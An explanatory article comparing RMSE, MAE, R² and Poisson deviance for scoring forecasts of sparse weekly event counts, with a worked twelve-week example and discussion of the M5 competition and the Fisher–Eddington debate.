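# Reading forecast accuracy for weekly event counts: RMSE, MAE and negative R²

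## Weekly counts and the three usual error measures

A forecast of a weekly event count is a predicted number of events in a coming week, such as ambulance calls in a district, cases of a disease, attacks in a region or sales of a spare part. Health agencies, fire services, security analysts and shops all make such forecasts, with methods ranging from repeating last week's figure to training a neural network. Once the actual counts are known, forecasters usually judge accuracy with three measures: the root mean squared error (RMSE), the mean absolute error (MAE) and the coefficient of determination (R²). *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Adegoke, 2025), for example, uses all three to score forecasts of weekly terrorist incidents by region and by country.

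The best forecaster on counts like these often seems to depend on which of the three measures is used. R² is also often negative, which puzzles readers who learned it as a share of variance between 0 and 1.

### What weekly counts look like

A small invented series will serve for the calculations:

0, 1, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 1, 9, 0, 0, 5

The twelve weeks had eighteen events in total, so the mean is 1.5 events per week. The median, the middle value when the weeks are sorted by count, is 0 because seven of the twelve weeks had no events. The mean is higher than the median because counts cannot fall below zero but can rise far above it. Two busy weeks, with 9 and 5 events, account for fourteen of the eighteen events.

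Statisticians call a series with many empty periods intermittent. Whether a series is intermittent depends partly on the length of the period. *Count data and intermittent demand*, a chapter of the demand-forecasting textbook by Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen, points out that a product with high weekly sales may have low daily sales and no sales in most hours. The chapter also shows why small counts need separate treatment. The bell curve of the normal distribution is a good enough description for a product that sells 20 units a month, but for one that sells 0.2 units a month it implies negative sales and fractions of a unit.

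Real series can look much like the invented one, which has 58% zeros and a mean of 1.5. Huang (2026), in *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts*, forecast weekly disease notifications in Japan's 47 prefectures. For one dangerous form of *E. coli* infection, 55% of the prefecture-weeks from 2012 to 2024 had no case and the mean was 1.51, though the largest count, 216, was far higher than any in the invented series. These figures pool large and small prefectures, so a single prefecture may look different. Amebiasis, a rarer infection in the same data, had no case in 78% of prefecture-weeks, a mean of 0.34 and a maximum of 13.

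### The Poisson distribution and overdispersion

How much should a weekly count jump about if nothing but chance is at work? The usual benchmark is the Poisson distribution. Suppose that events happen independently of one another, at a steady average rate of μ per week. The probability of exactly k events in a week is then

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

where k! stands for 1 × 2 × … × k, and 0! is 1. The distribution has a single parameter, μ, which is both its mean and its variance (the average squared distance from the mean). So a steady rate of 1.5 events per week implies a variance of 1.5 as well.

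The twelve weeks do not fit that description. With μ = 1.5, the formula gives an empty week a probability of e^(−1.5), or 0.22, so twelve weeks should include two or three empty ones, but the series has seven. A week with nine or more events should occur about once in 36,000 weeks, or nearly 700 years, but one of these twelve weeks has nine. The variance is also too large. The squared deviations from the mean are 2.25 for each of the seven 0s, 0.25 for each of the two 1s and the 2, 12.25 for the 5 and 56.25 for the 9. They sum to 85, and dividing by 12 gives a variance of 7.1, which is 4.7 times the mean.

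Real event counts are usually overdispersed, meaning that their variance is larger than their mean. The ratio of variance to mean was 7.7 for the *E. coli* notifications and 7.9 for syphilis in Huang's data. The Poisson distribution assumes a steady rate and independent events, and both assumptions can fail. The national weekly average for *E. coli* runs from 10 at the low point of the year to 203 at the summer peak, and one contaminated meal can cause a cluster of cases.

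Large counts can be overdispersed too. Fass, Ziou and Auclair-Fortier (2026), in *Means vs. Foundation Models for Emergency Call Forecasting*, studied daily emergency calls in two regions of Quebec. The daily count averaged 273 and never fell below 179. A Poisson count with a mean of 273 would have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 16.5. The actual standard deviation was 37.36, so the variance was 5.10 times the mean.

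Many zeros don't prove overdispersion either. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) includes a monthly series of AI incidents in which 57% of the months have none, almost the same share as in the twelve-week series. The mean is 0.62 incidents per month, and a Poisson distribution with that mean would have zeros in 54% of months. The variance is 0.75, just 1.2 times the mean, and no month had more than four incidents, so the series is close to Poisson even though it is sparse. The twelve-week series has more zeros than a Poisson distribution with its mean would predict, and it also has one week with a count of 9.

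Ignoring overdispersion matters most for busy weeks. *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026) found that, on a catalogue of weekly earthquake counts, Poisson forecasts understated the probability of a busy week by a factor of 8.3. Adding one parameter for the spread removed the shortfall. Busy weeks also produce the largest forecast errors, so they weigh heavily in the scores.

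### From forecasts to scores

A point forecast is a single number given in advance for one week's count. It can be a value such as 1.5, even though the count itself is always a whole number. "Forecaster" here means whatever produces the point forecasts, whether a person, a fixed rule or a trained model.

The test period is the set of weeks used to score the forecaster, and those weeks must not be used to build it. With data ordered in time, the natural choice is to hold back the latest weeks. Adegoke trained models on 70% of the weeks, tuned them on another 15%, and kept the final 15% for the test. Two averages are easy to confuse here. The training mean is the average count before the test period, so it can be used in forecasting. The test mean is the average over the test period and can't be known until that period ends.

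For each test week, the error is the forecast minus the outcome, so a forecast that is too high has a positive error. Many statisticians subtract the other way round. *Error measures*, another chapter of the same textbook, advises agreeing on the sign before discussing errors. The choice does not affect RMSE, MAE or R², but it reverses the sign of the bias, which is the plain average of the errors, or the average forecast minus the average outcome.

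Bias alone is a poor guide to accuracy because errors in opposite directions cancel. The chapter gives an example in which demand alternates between 10 and 12. A constant forecast of 11 has zero bias but misses by 1 every time, while a forecast that alternates between 9.5 and 11.5 has a bias of −0.5 but misses by only 0.5. Measuring the size of the errors requires removing their signs before averaging, either by taking absolute values or by squaring.

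Write y for the outcome of a week, f for its forecast, n for the number of test weeks, ȳ for the test mean, and Σ for a sum over the test weeks. Then:

MAE = Σ|f − y| / n

MSE = Σ(f − y)² / n

RMSE = √MSE

R² = 1 − Σ(f − y)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

The MAE is the average size of a miss, in events per week. The mean squared error (MSE) is in squared events, which are hard to interpret. Its square root, the RMSE, is in events per week again. Because squaring gives large misses extra weight, the RMSE is never smaller than the MAE. The two are equal only when every miss has the same size, and a few very large misses among many small ones make the RMSE much larger than the MAE.

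MAE and RMSE are hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the series. In the Quebec data, a next-day forecast built from a generalised average of past call volumes had an MAE of 25.07 calls and an RMSE of 31.5. Its average miss was only 8.3% of the day's calls, whereas a miss of 1.5 events per week in the twelve-week series is as large as the series mean. Percentage errors are the obvious way to account for scale when counts are large, but they fail for intermittent counts because they divide each miss by the outcome, which is zero in seven of the twelve weeks.

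R² solves the problem of scale in another way, by comparing the forecaster's summed squared error with that of a mean baseline, which forecasts the same average count for every week. In the formula above, that average is the test mean. Perfect forecasts score 1, the test mean scores 0, and a forecaster with twice the test mean's summed squared error scores −1. Despite its name, R² in this definition is not the square of anything, so it can be negative, and it has no lower limit. Over one test period the denominator is the same for every forecaster, so R² and RMSE rank forecasters in the same order.

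### Five forecasters on the same twelve weeks

We compare five simple forecasters. Four predict the same number every week: 0, 1.5, 2 or 2.5. The 1.5 is the test mean, which no forecaster could have known in advance. The 2.5 is based on the assumption that the weeks before the test period were busier and averaged 2.5 events. The fifth forecaster repeats the previous week's count, starting from 0.

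This is the full arithmetic for the forecaster that repeats last week's count:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 18 |
| Forecast | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Error | 0 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −8 | 9 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
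| Size of error | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 29 |
| Squared error | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 64 | 81 | 0 | 25 | 181 |

The MAE is 29/12 = 2.42. The MSE is 181/12 = 15.08, so the RMSE is 3.88. R² is 1 − 181/85 = −1.13, and the bias is −5/12 = −0.42. The outbreak of nine events causes two large errors, one in week 9, when the forecast was 1, and another in week 10, when the forecast was 9 and no events occurred. Those two weeks account for 17 of the 29 in total absolute error and 145 of the 181 in total squared error.

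The same steps give the other rows:

| Forecaster | MAE | RMSE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1.50 | 3.06 | −0.32 |
| Always 1.5 (test mean) | 1.92 | 2.66 | 0 |
| Always 2 | 2.17 | 2.71 | −0.04 |
| Always 2.5 (training mean) | 2.50 | 2.84 | −0.14 |
| Last week's count | 2.42 | 3.88 | −1.13 |

The forecaster that always predicts 0 has the lowest MAE in this table, missing by an average of 1.50 events per week, compared with 1.92 for the test mean. Yet it predicted none of the eighteen events, its R² is −0.32, and its RMSE is the second worst of the five. *Forecasting Performance Evaluation and Reporting* cites Steve Morlidge for the general rule that, when at least half the periods are zero, forecasting zero every time gives the lowest average absolute error, however large the other counts are. The measures disagree because forecasting the median minimizes absolute error while forecasting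 the mean minimizes squared error, and in this series the median and mean are 1.5 events apart.

The row for the training mean is also odd. This forecaster predicts the training mean, the only mean available when the forecasts were due, and its R² is −0.14, even though people commonly read a negative R² as "worse than just predicting the mean".

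## The case for squared error: forecasting the expected count

People who favour squared error see the low MAE of always forecasting 0 as a reason to distrust MAE. They want a forecast to be the expected count, which is the average of all the counts the week might have, weighted by their probabilities. That aim calls for a score that the expected count minimizes.

### Why the mean minimizes squared error

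Let Y be the unknown count of a coming week, μ its mean and f the forecast. The error splits into two parts, f − Y = (f − μ) + (μ − Y), and squaring it gives

(f − Y)² = (f − μ)² + 2(f − μ)(μ − Y) + (μ − Y)²

Now take the expected value E of each term. The first is a fixed number. The middle one is zero, since Y equals μ on average, and the last is the variance of Y by definition. So

E(f − Y)² = Var(Y) + (f − μ)²

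The forecaster cannot change the variance. The other term is zero when f = μ and positive otherwise, so the mean is the best forecast. This holds for any distribution with finite variance.

The same identity holds for the twelve weeks. Their variance is 7.08, so a constant forecast f has an MSE of 7.08 + (f − 1.5)². The MSE is 7.33 for forecasting 2 every week and 9.33 for forecasting 0, and the square roots are the RMSEs of 2.71 and 3.06 found earlier. The curve is flat near its lowest point, so forecasting half an event too high every week raises the RMSE only from 2.66 to 2.71.

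A useful forecaster changes its forecast from week to week. For that case Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2022), in *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, a guide written for Swiss actuaries, give a longer version of the identity. Write m for the mean count given everything the forecaster knew that week. Then

E(f − Y)² = Var(Y) − Var(m) + E(f − m)²

Suppose half the weeks are quiet, with a Poisson rate of 0.5, and half are busy, with a rate of 2.5. Forecasting 1.5 every week gives an expected squared error of 2.5, which is the variance of the counts. Of this, 1.5 is the average variance from chance within each kind of week, and 1 comes from the difference between the two kinds. A forecaster who knows which kind of week is coming and forecasts 0.5 or 2.5 accordingly reduces the error to 1.5. One who knows this but overreacts, forecasting 0 or 3, gets 1.75. Expected squared error is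 therefore lowest when the forecaster knows which kind of week is coming and forecasts its expected count.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) shows that a score that doesn't match the forecaster's aim can rank a poor forecast above a good one. It simulates a volatile asset value which, like a sparse count, is usually small and sometimes large. A "statistician" forecasts the true mean for each day, an "optimist" always forecasts 5 and a "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 days the statistician has the lowest mean squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist has a slightly lower mean absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 against 0.97, because absolute error favours forecasts of the median. The statistician could have reached 0.86 by reporting medians. Gneiting recommends telling forecasters in advance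 either which score will apply or which quantity to report.

### Expected counts add up

The main practical reason for a planner to ask for the mean is that weekly means can be added to get the mean for a longer period. If a spare part sells at a Poisson rate of 0.5 a week, its expected sales over 52 weeks are 52 × 0.5 = 26, even if sales in one week affect sales in the next. The weekly median is 0, because 61% of weeks have no sale, so adding 52 weekly medians gives 0. If the weeks are independent, the median of the yearly total is actually 26.

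In the twelve-week series, a forecast of 1.5 every week adds up to the eighteen events that occurred, while the forecasts with the best MAE add up to zero. This difference matters to a manager who sets a quarterly budget from weekly forecasts.

Expected counts can also be added across places. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues, 2024) compared five models that forecast the expected number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in Italy over the next seven days. Each model gives an expected count for each of 8,993 grid cells, and the forecast for the whole country is their sum. Forecasts of each cell's full probability distribution are harder to combine, because the distribution of the total depends on how the cells vary together.

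A second reason to use squared error applies when the harm from a miss grows faster than the size of the miss. Squared error counts one miss of eight events as 64 and eight misses of one event as 8 in total. An ambulance district may absorb one unexpected call a week without trouble, whereas eight in the same week could mean overtime, borrowed crews and late arrivals. The harm need not grow as the square of the miss, though. Fissler and colleagues advise anyone who knows the actual cost of a miss to score forecasts with that cost directly. Their example is a windmill owner who sells electricity in advance and pays a known price for delivering too little or too much.

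### The defence of RMSE and the normal distribution

The best-known defence of RMSE in the geosciences is a reply to Willmott and Matsuura, who had recommended MAE instead. In *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)?*, Chai and Draxler (2014) argue that RMSE is the better summary when errors follow a normal distribution. If those errors are also unbiased, RMSE estimates their standard deviation, which determines the whole distribution. A reader can then use the RMSE to work out how often a miss of any given size will occur.

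Chai and Draxler calculated the RMSE of simulated normal errors with a true standard deviation of 1. It was between 1.00 and 1.05 in five samples of 100 errors each, but ranged from 0.65 to 1.48 in five samples of four. For samples of four or ten, they recommend listing the individual errors instead of any summary, and that advice seems to apply to a twelve-week test period.

Some of Chai and Draxler's other arguments for RMSE don't depend on the normal distribution. RMSE usually separates models more clearly than MAE does because it gives more weight to large misses. It is also easier to use in fitting a model, because the square has a smooth slope everywhere, while the absolute value has a corner at zero. They also answer the objection that measures built on squares break the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. MSE does break it. Distances of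 2, 3 and 4 obey the rule, but their squares do not, since 16 is more than 4 + 9. Taking the square root fixes this, so RMSE is a proper distance. However, Chai and Draxler do not call RMSE superior, and they recommend reporting several measures together.

The link between squares and the normal distribution comes from likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the data that actually occurred. Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, sets out the steps. If errors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, an error of size e has the probability density

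exp(−e² / 2σ²) / √(2πσ²)

For n independent errors with the same σ, multiply the densities to get the likelihood L, then take the logarithm:

log L = −(n/2) log(2πσ²) − Σ(f − y)² / 2σ²

The forecasts appear only in the last term, so for any value of σ, the forecaster with the smallest sum of squared errors has the highest likelihood. The same steps lead to other measures for other error distributions, such as MAE for the Laplace distribution.

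The result assumes that errors are normal, are independent, and have the same spread every week. Weekly counts usually violate the first and third assumptions. For the spare part with a forecast of 0.5, the errors are lopsided. The forecast can never be more than 0.5 too high, because sales cannot be negative, but it is too low by 1.5 or more in 9% of weeks.

The spread is not constant either, since a Poisson variance changes with the rate. For Japan's *E. coli* notifications, even without overdispersion, the variance at the summer peak would be about twenty times that at the low point of the year. A miss of 10 adds the same amount to a sum of squares in both seasons, though it is large for winter and ordinary for August. The problem is milder for large, steady counts. A Poisson distribution with a mean in the hundreds is nearly symmetric.

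The likelihood argument fails for sparse counts, and so does the idea that RMSE describes the whole distribution of errors. The derivation for the mean still holds because it doesn't assume a normal distribution. Squared error therefore favours the right quantity, the expected count, but may be an inefficient way to find out who forecasts it best.

### Other scores that favour the mean

Squared error is not the only score that the mean minimizes. A score is consistent for the mean if its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the mean, and there is an endless family of such scores, known as Bregman functions. To build one, choose any convex function φ, that is, a curve that bends upwards, and write φ′ for its slope. The penalty for forecasting f when the outcome is y is

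S(f, y) = φ(y) − φ(f) − φ′(f)(y − f)

On a graph, this is the vertical gap at y between the curve and its tangent line at f. When φ(x) = x², the formula reduces to (f − y)².

The proof of consistency is short. Taking expected values replaces y by μ in the last term, and the extra penalty for reporting f instead of μ comes to

E S(f, Y) − E S(μ, Y) = φ(μ) − φ(f) − φ′(f)(μ − f)

The right-hand side is again the gap between the curve and a tangent. A curve that bends upwards never falls below its tangents, so the gap cannot be negative. Leonard Savage proved the converse in 1971, that under mild conditions every score consistent for the mean has this form. Gneiting reports that Savage also showed that squared error and its multiples are the only symmetric scores of this form. *Autocalibration and Tweedie-dominance for Insurance Pricing with Machine Learning* (2021) points out that the other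 scores can penalize forecasts that are too low more than those that are too high, or the reverse.

For counts the natural member is the Poisson deviance, which comes from φ(x) = 2(x log x − x):

D(f, y) = 2(y log(y/f) + f − y)

When y is 0, the first term is 0 and the penalty is 2f. Unlike squared error, the deviance takes account of scale. If the forecast is 10 and the outcome is 20, the squared error is 100 and the deviance is 7.7. If the forecast is 100 and the outcome is 110, the squared error is still 100, but the deviance is only 0.97 because a miss of 10 is unremarkable at that level.

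This is how the five forecasters fare on the twelve weeks:

| Forecaster | RMSE | Mean Poisson deviance |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1.5 (test mean) | 2.66 | 3.65 |
| Always 2 | 2.71 | 3.79 |
| Always 2.5 (training mean) | 2.84 | 4.12 |
| Always 0 | 3.06 | infinite |
| Last week's count | 3.88 | infinite |

The three positive constants keep their order. The other two forecasters have infinite scores because each gave an expected count of 0 for a week in which at least one event occurred. This penalty is harsh but logical, because a count that cannot be negative has a mean of 0 only if events are impossible. Forecasts scored with the deviance therefore have to stay above zero.

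The Poisson deviance does not require Poisson data. It ranks forecasters exactly as the Poisson likelihood does, but its Bregman form makes it consistent for the mean even when counts are overdispersed. Brehmer and colleagues stress this for earthquakes, which cluster strongly, and *Comparative evaluation of point process forecasts* (2021) reaches the same conclusion for forecasts of events spread over space and time.

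Fissler and colleagues argue that a score derived from the likelihood of the data's own distribution should need fewer observations to separate two models. In their simulation, outcomes followed a skewed gamma distribution, and the task was to tell a correct model from a constant forecast. The score derived from the gamma distribution stabilized fastest, and the Poisson deviance was among those close behind, while a few extreme data points disturbed the squared error. They warn that small changes to the simulated data altered the results a great deal, so this finding is only suggestive.

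The choice of score within the family can change which model ranks first. Over 5,514 daily forecasts for Italy, Brehmer and colleagues found that a model called LM had the best squared error, 0.8407 against 0.8421 for LRWA, a weighted average of LM and two other models. LRWA had the best Poisson score, 2.69 against 2.71 for LM. Both scores are consistent for the mean, so a forecaster that knew the true mean would be expected to rank first on either, but when every model is imperfect, the ranking can change because the scores penalize errors differently.

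Brehmer and colleagues explain the weighting in terms of decisions. An authority might take a precaution whenever the expected count exceeds some threshold, which is low if the precaution is a small burden compared with the harm it prevents. Squared error weights all thresholds equally, while the Poisson score gives most weight to low ones. Brehmer and colleagues consider the Poisson score more relevant to their problem because precautions against damaging earthquakes make sense even at very small expected counts. A warehouse manager who acts only when expected demand is high might reasonably prefer squared error.

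### Squared error in the M5 competition

The largest public test of forecasts for sparse counts used squared errors. The M5 competition ran on the Kaggle platform from March to June 2020, using daily unit sales from ten Walmart stores in three American states. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes the design. Of the 42,840 series, 30,490 were for single products in single stores, and the rest were totals by product, department, store, state and so on. Most of the series were intermittent, according to the organisers' page, University of Nicosia's *M5 competition*. Teams had to forecast the last 28 days.

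The organisers scored each series with the root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE). With h test days and a training sample of m days,

RMSSE = √[ (1/h) Σ(y_t − f_t)² ÷ (1/(m − 1)) Σ(y_t − y_{t−1})² ]

where the first sum runs over the test days and the second over the training days from the second onwards. The divisor is the MSE of a forecaster that repeats the previous value, and for each product it covers only the days after the first sale. Scaling makes a slow product comparable with a fast one. If the twelve weeks were a training sample, the ten week-to-week changes after the first event would have a mean square of 180/10 = 18. An RMSE of 3 in the following weeks would then give an RMSSE of 3/√18 = 0.71.

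Makridakis and colleagues say they avoided absolute errors because many of the series have lots of zeros. Forecasting the median minimises absolute error, so using it would have favoured methods with forecasts close to zero, when the aim was to forecast average sales. The rules also relied on means adding up, because teams submitted forecasts only for single products in single stores and the organisers summed them to get the forecasts for all the totals. Forecasting the median of 0 for thousands of slow-selling products would have made the store totals far too low.

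Of 5,507 teams, 415 beat the best of the organisers' standard methods, and the winner beat it by 22.4%. The overall score weighted each series by its recent sales in dollars. The top 50 teams improved on the best standard method by an average of 40% for total sales but only about 3% for individual products, whose sales were often zero.

Squared error decided the prize, but four of the five winning teams trained their models on other losses. Three used a loss from the Tweedie family, a set of distributions that includes the Poisson and can combine many exact zeros with a long tail of large values. The fourth used the Poisson loss. These losses are also consistent for the mean, so the teams were still forecasting the quantity the organisers wanted, using losses better suited to counts. The competition was not a controlled comparison of losses, because the winners differed from the other teams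 in many other ways.

### When one week decides the score

The usual objection to squared error is that it is too sensitive to extreme values. With a forecast of 1.5 every week, the week of nine events contributes 56.25 of the total squared error of 85, or 66%, which is more than the other eleven weeks combined. Removing that week would change the scores substantially.

In many uses, the week with nine events should count for as much of the total as squared error gives it. An ambulance service runs short of crews in that week, and nobody suffers because a quiet week had one call instead of none. Playing down the busy week would mean judging the forecaster on the weeks when the forecast hardly mattered. Chai and Draxler allow discarding outliers that are several orders of magnitude larger than the other values, a suggestion that Hodson criticizes. Discarding the busy week would be hard to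 justify in any case, because all nine events were real, unless someone entered a month's reports under one date. A planner who accepts that busy weeks matter but finds 66% excessive can use the Poisson deviance, under which the same week makes up 39% of the total.

The reply is weaker when no one could have foreseen the busy week, because a large count then favours whoever happened to forecast high. In week 9, always 2.5 has a squared error of 42.25 and always 1.5 has 56.25, yet neither forecast indicated an outbreak. Over all twelve weeks, always 2.5 has the higher total, 97 to 85. If a thirteenth week had also brought nine events, always 2.5 would have had the lower total, 139.25 to 141.25.

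## The case for absolute error: forecasting the typical week

People who prefer MAE argue that it matches the ordinary meaning of "average error". If a forecaster misses by 0, 1 and 5 events in three weeks, most readers would call the average miss 2 events, which is the MAE. The RMSE for the same weeks is 2.94, which has no such simple interpretation.

Under MAE, one miss of eight events counts the same as eight misses of one. This suits anyone whose losses are proportional to the size of the miss. Suppose each event needs one shift and a depot staffs to the forecast. If the depot loses $200 on each unneeded shift and pays $200 extra for each shift it fills at short notice, its average weekly loss is $200 times the MAE.

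### Freak weeks and typing errors

MAE also limits the influence of a single week. With a forecast of 1.5 every week, the week of nine events makes up 33% of the total absolute error, compared with 66% of the total squared error. The difference matters most when the large count is a mistake. Suppose a clerk had typed 90 instead of 9:

| Forecaster | MAE, correct | MAE, with the typing error | RMSE, correct | RMSE, with the typing error |
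|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1.50 | 8.25 | 3.06 | 26.03 |
| Always 1.5 | 1.92 | 8.67 | 2.66 | 25.59 |
| Always 2 | 2.17 | 8.92 | 2.71 | 25.47 |
| Always 2.5 | 2.50 | 9.25 | 2.84 | 25.35 |

Both measures rise steeply, so bad data affects MAE too. But every MAE rises by the same 6.75 events, because all four forecasts were already below 9 and the mistake moves the outcome equally far from each of them, so the order of the forecasters by MAE stays the same. Under RMSE, the order of the three positive constants reverses, and the highest forecast now looks best.

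A single unusual value can also give the less skilled of two forecasters the lower MSE. *Error measures* returns to its example of demand alternating between 10 and 12, where a forecast that follows the pattern but is half a unit too low beats a constant forecast of 11. If one of the 10s becomes a 20, the constant forecast has the lower MSE, 9 against 11.25. The forecast that follows the pattern still has the lower MAE, 1.5 against 1.8.

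Something similar happened in the M-Competition, a large contest of forecasting methods reported in 1982. *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) reports that Chatfield later re-examined the results and found that five of the 1,001 series dominated the RMSE rankings, while the other 996 had little effect. This was partly because series with large numbers produce large errors. Pooling raw MAEs over series of very different scales would cause the same problem in a milder form.

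### Willmott and Matsuura on what RMSE measures

The best-known criticism of RMSE is about what it means more than its sensitivity to outliers. In *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE)*, Willmott and Matsuura (2005) argue that RMSE is a poor measure of average error because it depends on three things: the average size of the errors, how much those sizes vary, and the square root of the number of errors. A reader who sees only the RMSE can't tell how much each contributes.

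An identity makes the mixture of the first two visible. The mean of any set of squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so

RMSE² = MAE² + variance of the error sizes

Over the twelve weeks, always forecasting 2.5 has an MAE of 2.50, and repeating last week's count has a slightly lower MAE of 2.42. Squared RMSE equals squared MAE plus the variance of the absolute errors, which is 6.25 + 1.83 = 8.08 for the constant forecast and 5.84 + 9.24 = 15.08 for last week's count. Repeating last week's count has a much higher RMSE only because the sizes of its misses vary more.

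For a given MAE, the RMSE can range from the MAE, when all misses are the same size, to √n times the MAE, when one of the n weeks has all the error. Twelve absolute errors that add up to twelve events have an MAE of 1 and an RMSE between 1 and 3.46. With 52 weeks and the same MAE, the upper limit is 7.2. This part of the argument is weaker than the rest, because only the limit grows with √n. If the errors keep the same distribution with a finite variance, the RMSE approaches a fixed value as weeks are added. But a longer test period is more likely to include a freak week, so RMSEs from short and long periods may not be comparable.

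In *Climate and other models may be more accurate than reported*, Willmott, Robeson and Matsuura (2017) estimated five years of monthly rainfall at South American weather stations, leaving out each station's own record and using those of the surrounding stations. Stations with similar MAEs had quite different RMSEs, and the gap between RMSE and MAE tended to be larger at wet stations near the equator. The researchers conclude that RMSE "erratically" overestimates the average error, that policy makers who rely on it are likely to underrate climate models, and that researchers should report the MAE and the sample size instead.

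The word "overestimates" is fair only if the reader takes the RMSE for the average miss, as many readers probably do. Someone who cares more about large misses would answer that the extra term for uneven misses is the reason to use RMSE.

### Laplace errors and the dispute between Fisher and Eddington

MAE has a likelihood argument of its own, parallel to the one that links RMSE to the normal distribution. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak than the normal and longer tails. With a spread parameter b, an error of size e has the probability density

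exp(−e / b) / 2b

For n independent errors with the same b, the log-likelihood is

log L = −n log(2b) − Σ|f − y| / b

If errors follow a Laplace distribution, the likelihood depends on the forecasts only through the sum of absolute errors, so the forecaster with the lowest MAE has the highest likelihood. Hodson gives daily rainfall as a case where errors tend towards this distribution, and concludes that neither measure is inherently better. RMSE is the right choice for normal errors and MAE for Laplace errors, while for other errors some other measure will be better than both.

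When both RMSE and MAE are being considered, Hodson suggests weighting them by how well the normal and Laplace distributions, respectively, fit the errors. For the constant forecast of 1.5, with the best-fitting spread for each distribution, the Laplace likelihood is only 1.9 times the normal one, so the twelve weeks give almost no evidence for favoring Laplace. Neither distribution describes the errors of these forecasts well, because both are symmetric and the errors are lopsided.

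The argument about outliers is more than a century old. In *Stellar Movements* (1914), quoted in the blog post *a century ago*, the astronomer Arthur Eddington wrote that the mean of the errors, ignoring sign, was better than the mean square for judging a series of observations. The statistician Ronald Fisher replied in *A mathematical Examination of the Methods of determining the Accuracy of Observation* (1920) by showing that, for strictly normal data, the mean absolute deviation is only 88% efficient as a measure of spread. It therefore needs about 114 observations to match the precision that the standard deviation gets from 100. Hodson recounts that Fisher let Eddington add a footnote to note that absolute errors often did better in practice, because real observations usually include some outliers.

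John Tukey showed in 1960 that a few outlying values are enough to make Eddington right. He mixed normal data with a small share of values from a normal distribution three times as wide. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, reports that the mean deviation becomes the better measure in large samples when that share reaches 0.18%. In weekly data, that is one odd week in more than ten years. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, writes that Tukey's most decisive contribution to the field was recognizing this extreme sensitivity.

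This history supports MAE less than it seems to, because Fisher and Eddington disagreed about how to estimate the spread of measurement errors. An outlier in astronomy is usually a mistake, but a week with nine real events is part of what the forecaster is trying to predict. Hampel makes an exception for such cases, saying that robust methods don't apply when the quantity itself varies widely, as incomes do, and the aim is to estimate its expected value. The analyst can then only take great care with the extremes and "otherwise hope and pray".

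### Why the median minimizes absolute error

Let Y again be the unknown count and f the forecast. Raise the forecast by a small amount d, small enough that no whole number lies strictly between f and f + d. Every outcome at or below f is now d further away, and every outcome above f is d nearer. The expected absolute error therefore changes by

E|f + d − Y| − E|f − Y| = d × [P(Y ≤ f) − P(Y > f)]

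As long as more than half of the probability lies above f, raising the forecast reduces the expected absolute error. Once at least half lies at or below f, raising it no longer helps. The expected error is therefore smallest at the median. If exactly half lies at or below f, every forecast from f up to the next possible count is equally good. Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, proves the same result for a finite list of observations.

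Over the twelve weeks, moving the forecast from 0 to 1 makes the error one event larger in seven weeks and one event smaller in the other five, so the MAE rises by 2/12, from 1.50 to 1.67. Moving it from 1 to 2 makes the error larger in nine weeks and smaller in three, so the MAE rises by another 6/12, to 2.17. The sizes of the large counts don't affect these increases, which explains Morlidge's rule about series with at least half zeros.

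As with the mean, many scores are consistent for the median. Gneiting gives their general form, in which any increasing function of the count can replace the count itself. One example is the absolute difference between log(1 + f) and log(1 + y), so absolute error on the log scale still favours the median.

MAE gives equal weight to forecasts that are too low and too high, but the weights can be changed. If forecasting one event too few is three times as bad as forecasting one too many, the best forecast is a level that the count stays at or below in three weeks out of four. In the twelve-week series, that is any value from 1 to 2.

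### The zero forecast

When counts are sparse, the best forecast under MAE can be 0. A Poisson count with mean μ is zero with probability e^(−μ), which is more than one half when μ is below ln 2, or about 0.69. The median, and therefore the best forecast, is then 0. *Assessing predictive count data distributions* (Kolassa, 2016) illustrates this with series whose rates are 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6. The best forecast under MAE is 0 for all three, even though the highest rate is twelve times the lowest.

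At a rate of 0.5 events per week, a forecast of 0 has an absolute error equal to the count, so its expected MAE is 0.50. Its expected squared error is the variance plus the squared bias, 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, which gives an RMSE of 0.87. A forecast of 0.5 has no bias, so its expected squared error is just the variance and its RMSE is 0.71. With this forecast, the 61% of weeks that are empty each have an absolute error of 0.5. Positive and negative errors balance because the forecast equals the mean, so the weeks with events contribute the same amount to the MAE, which is 2 × 0.5 × 0.61 = 0.61.

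| Forecast, at a Poisson rate of 0.5 | Expected MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

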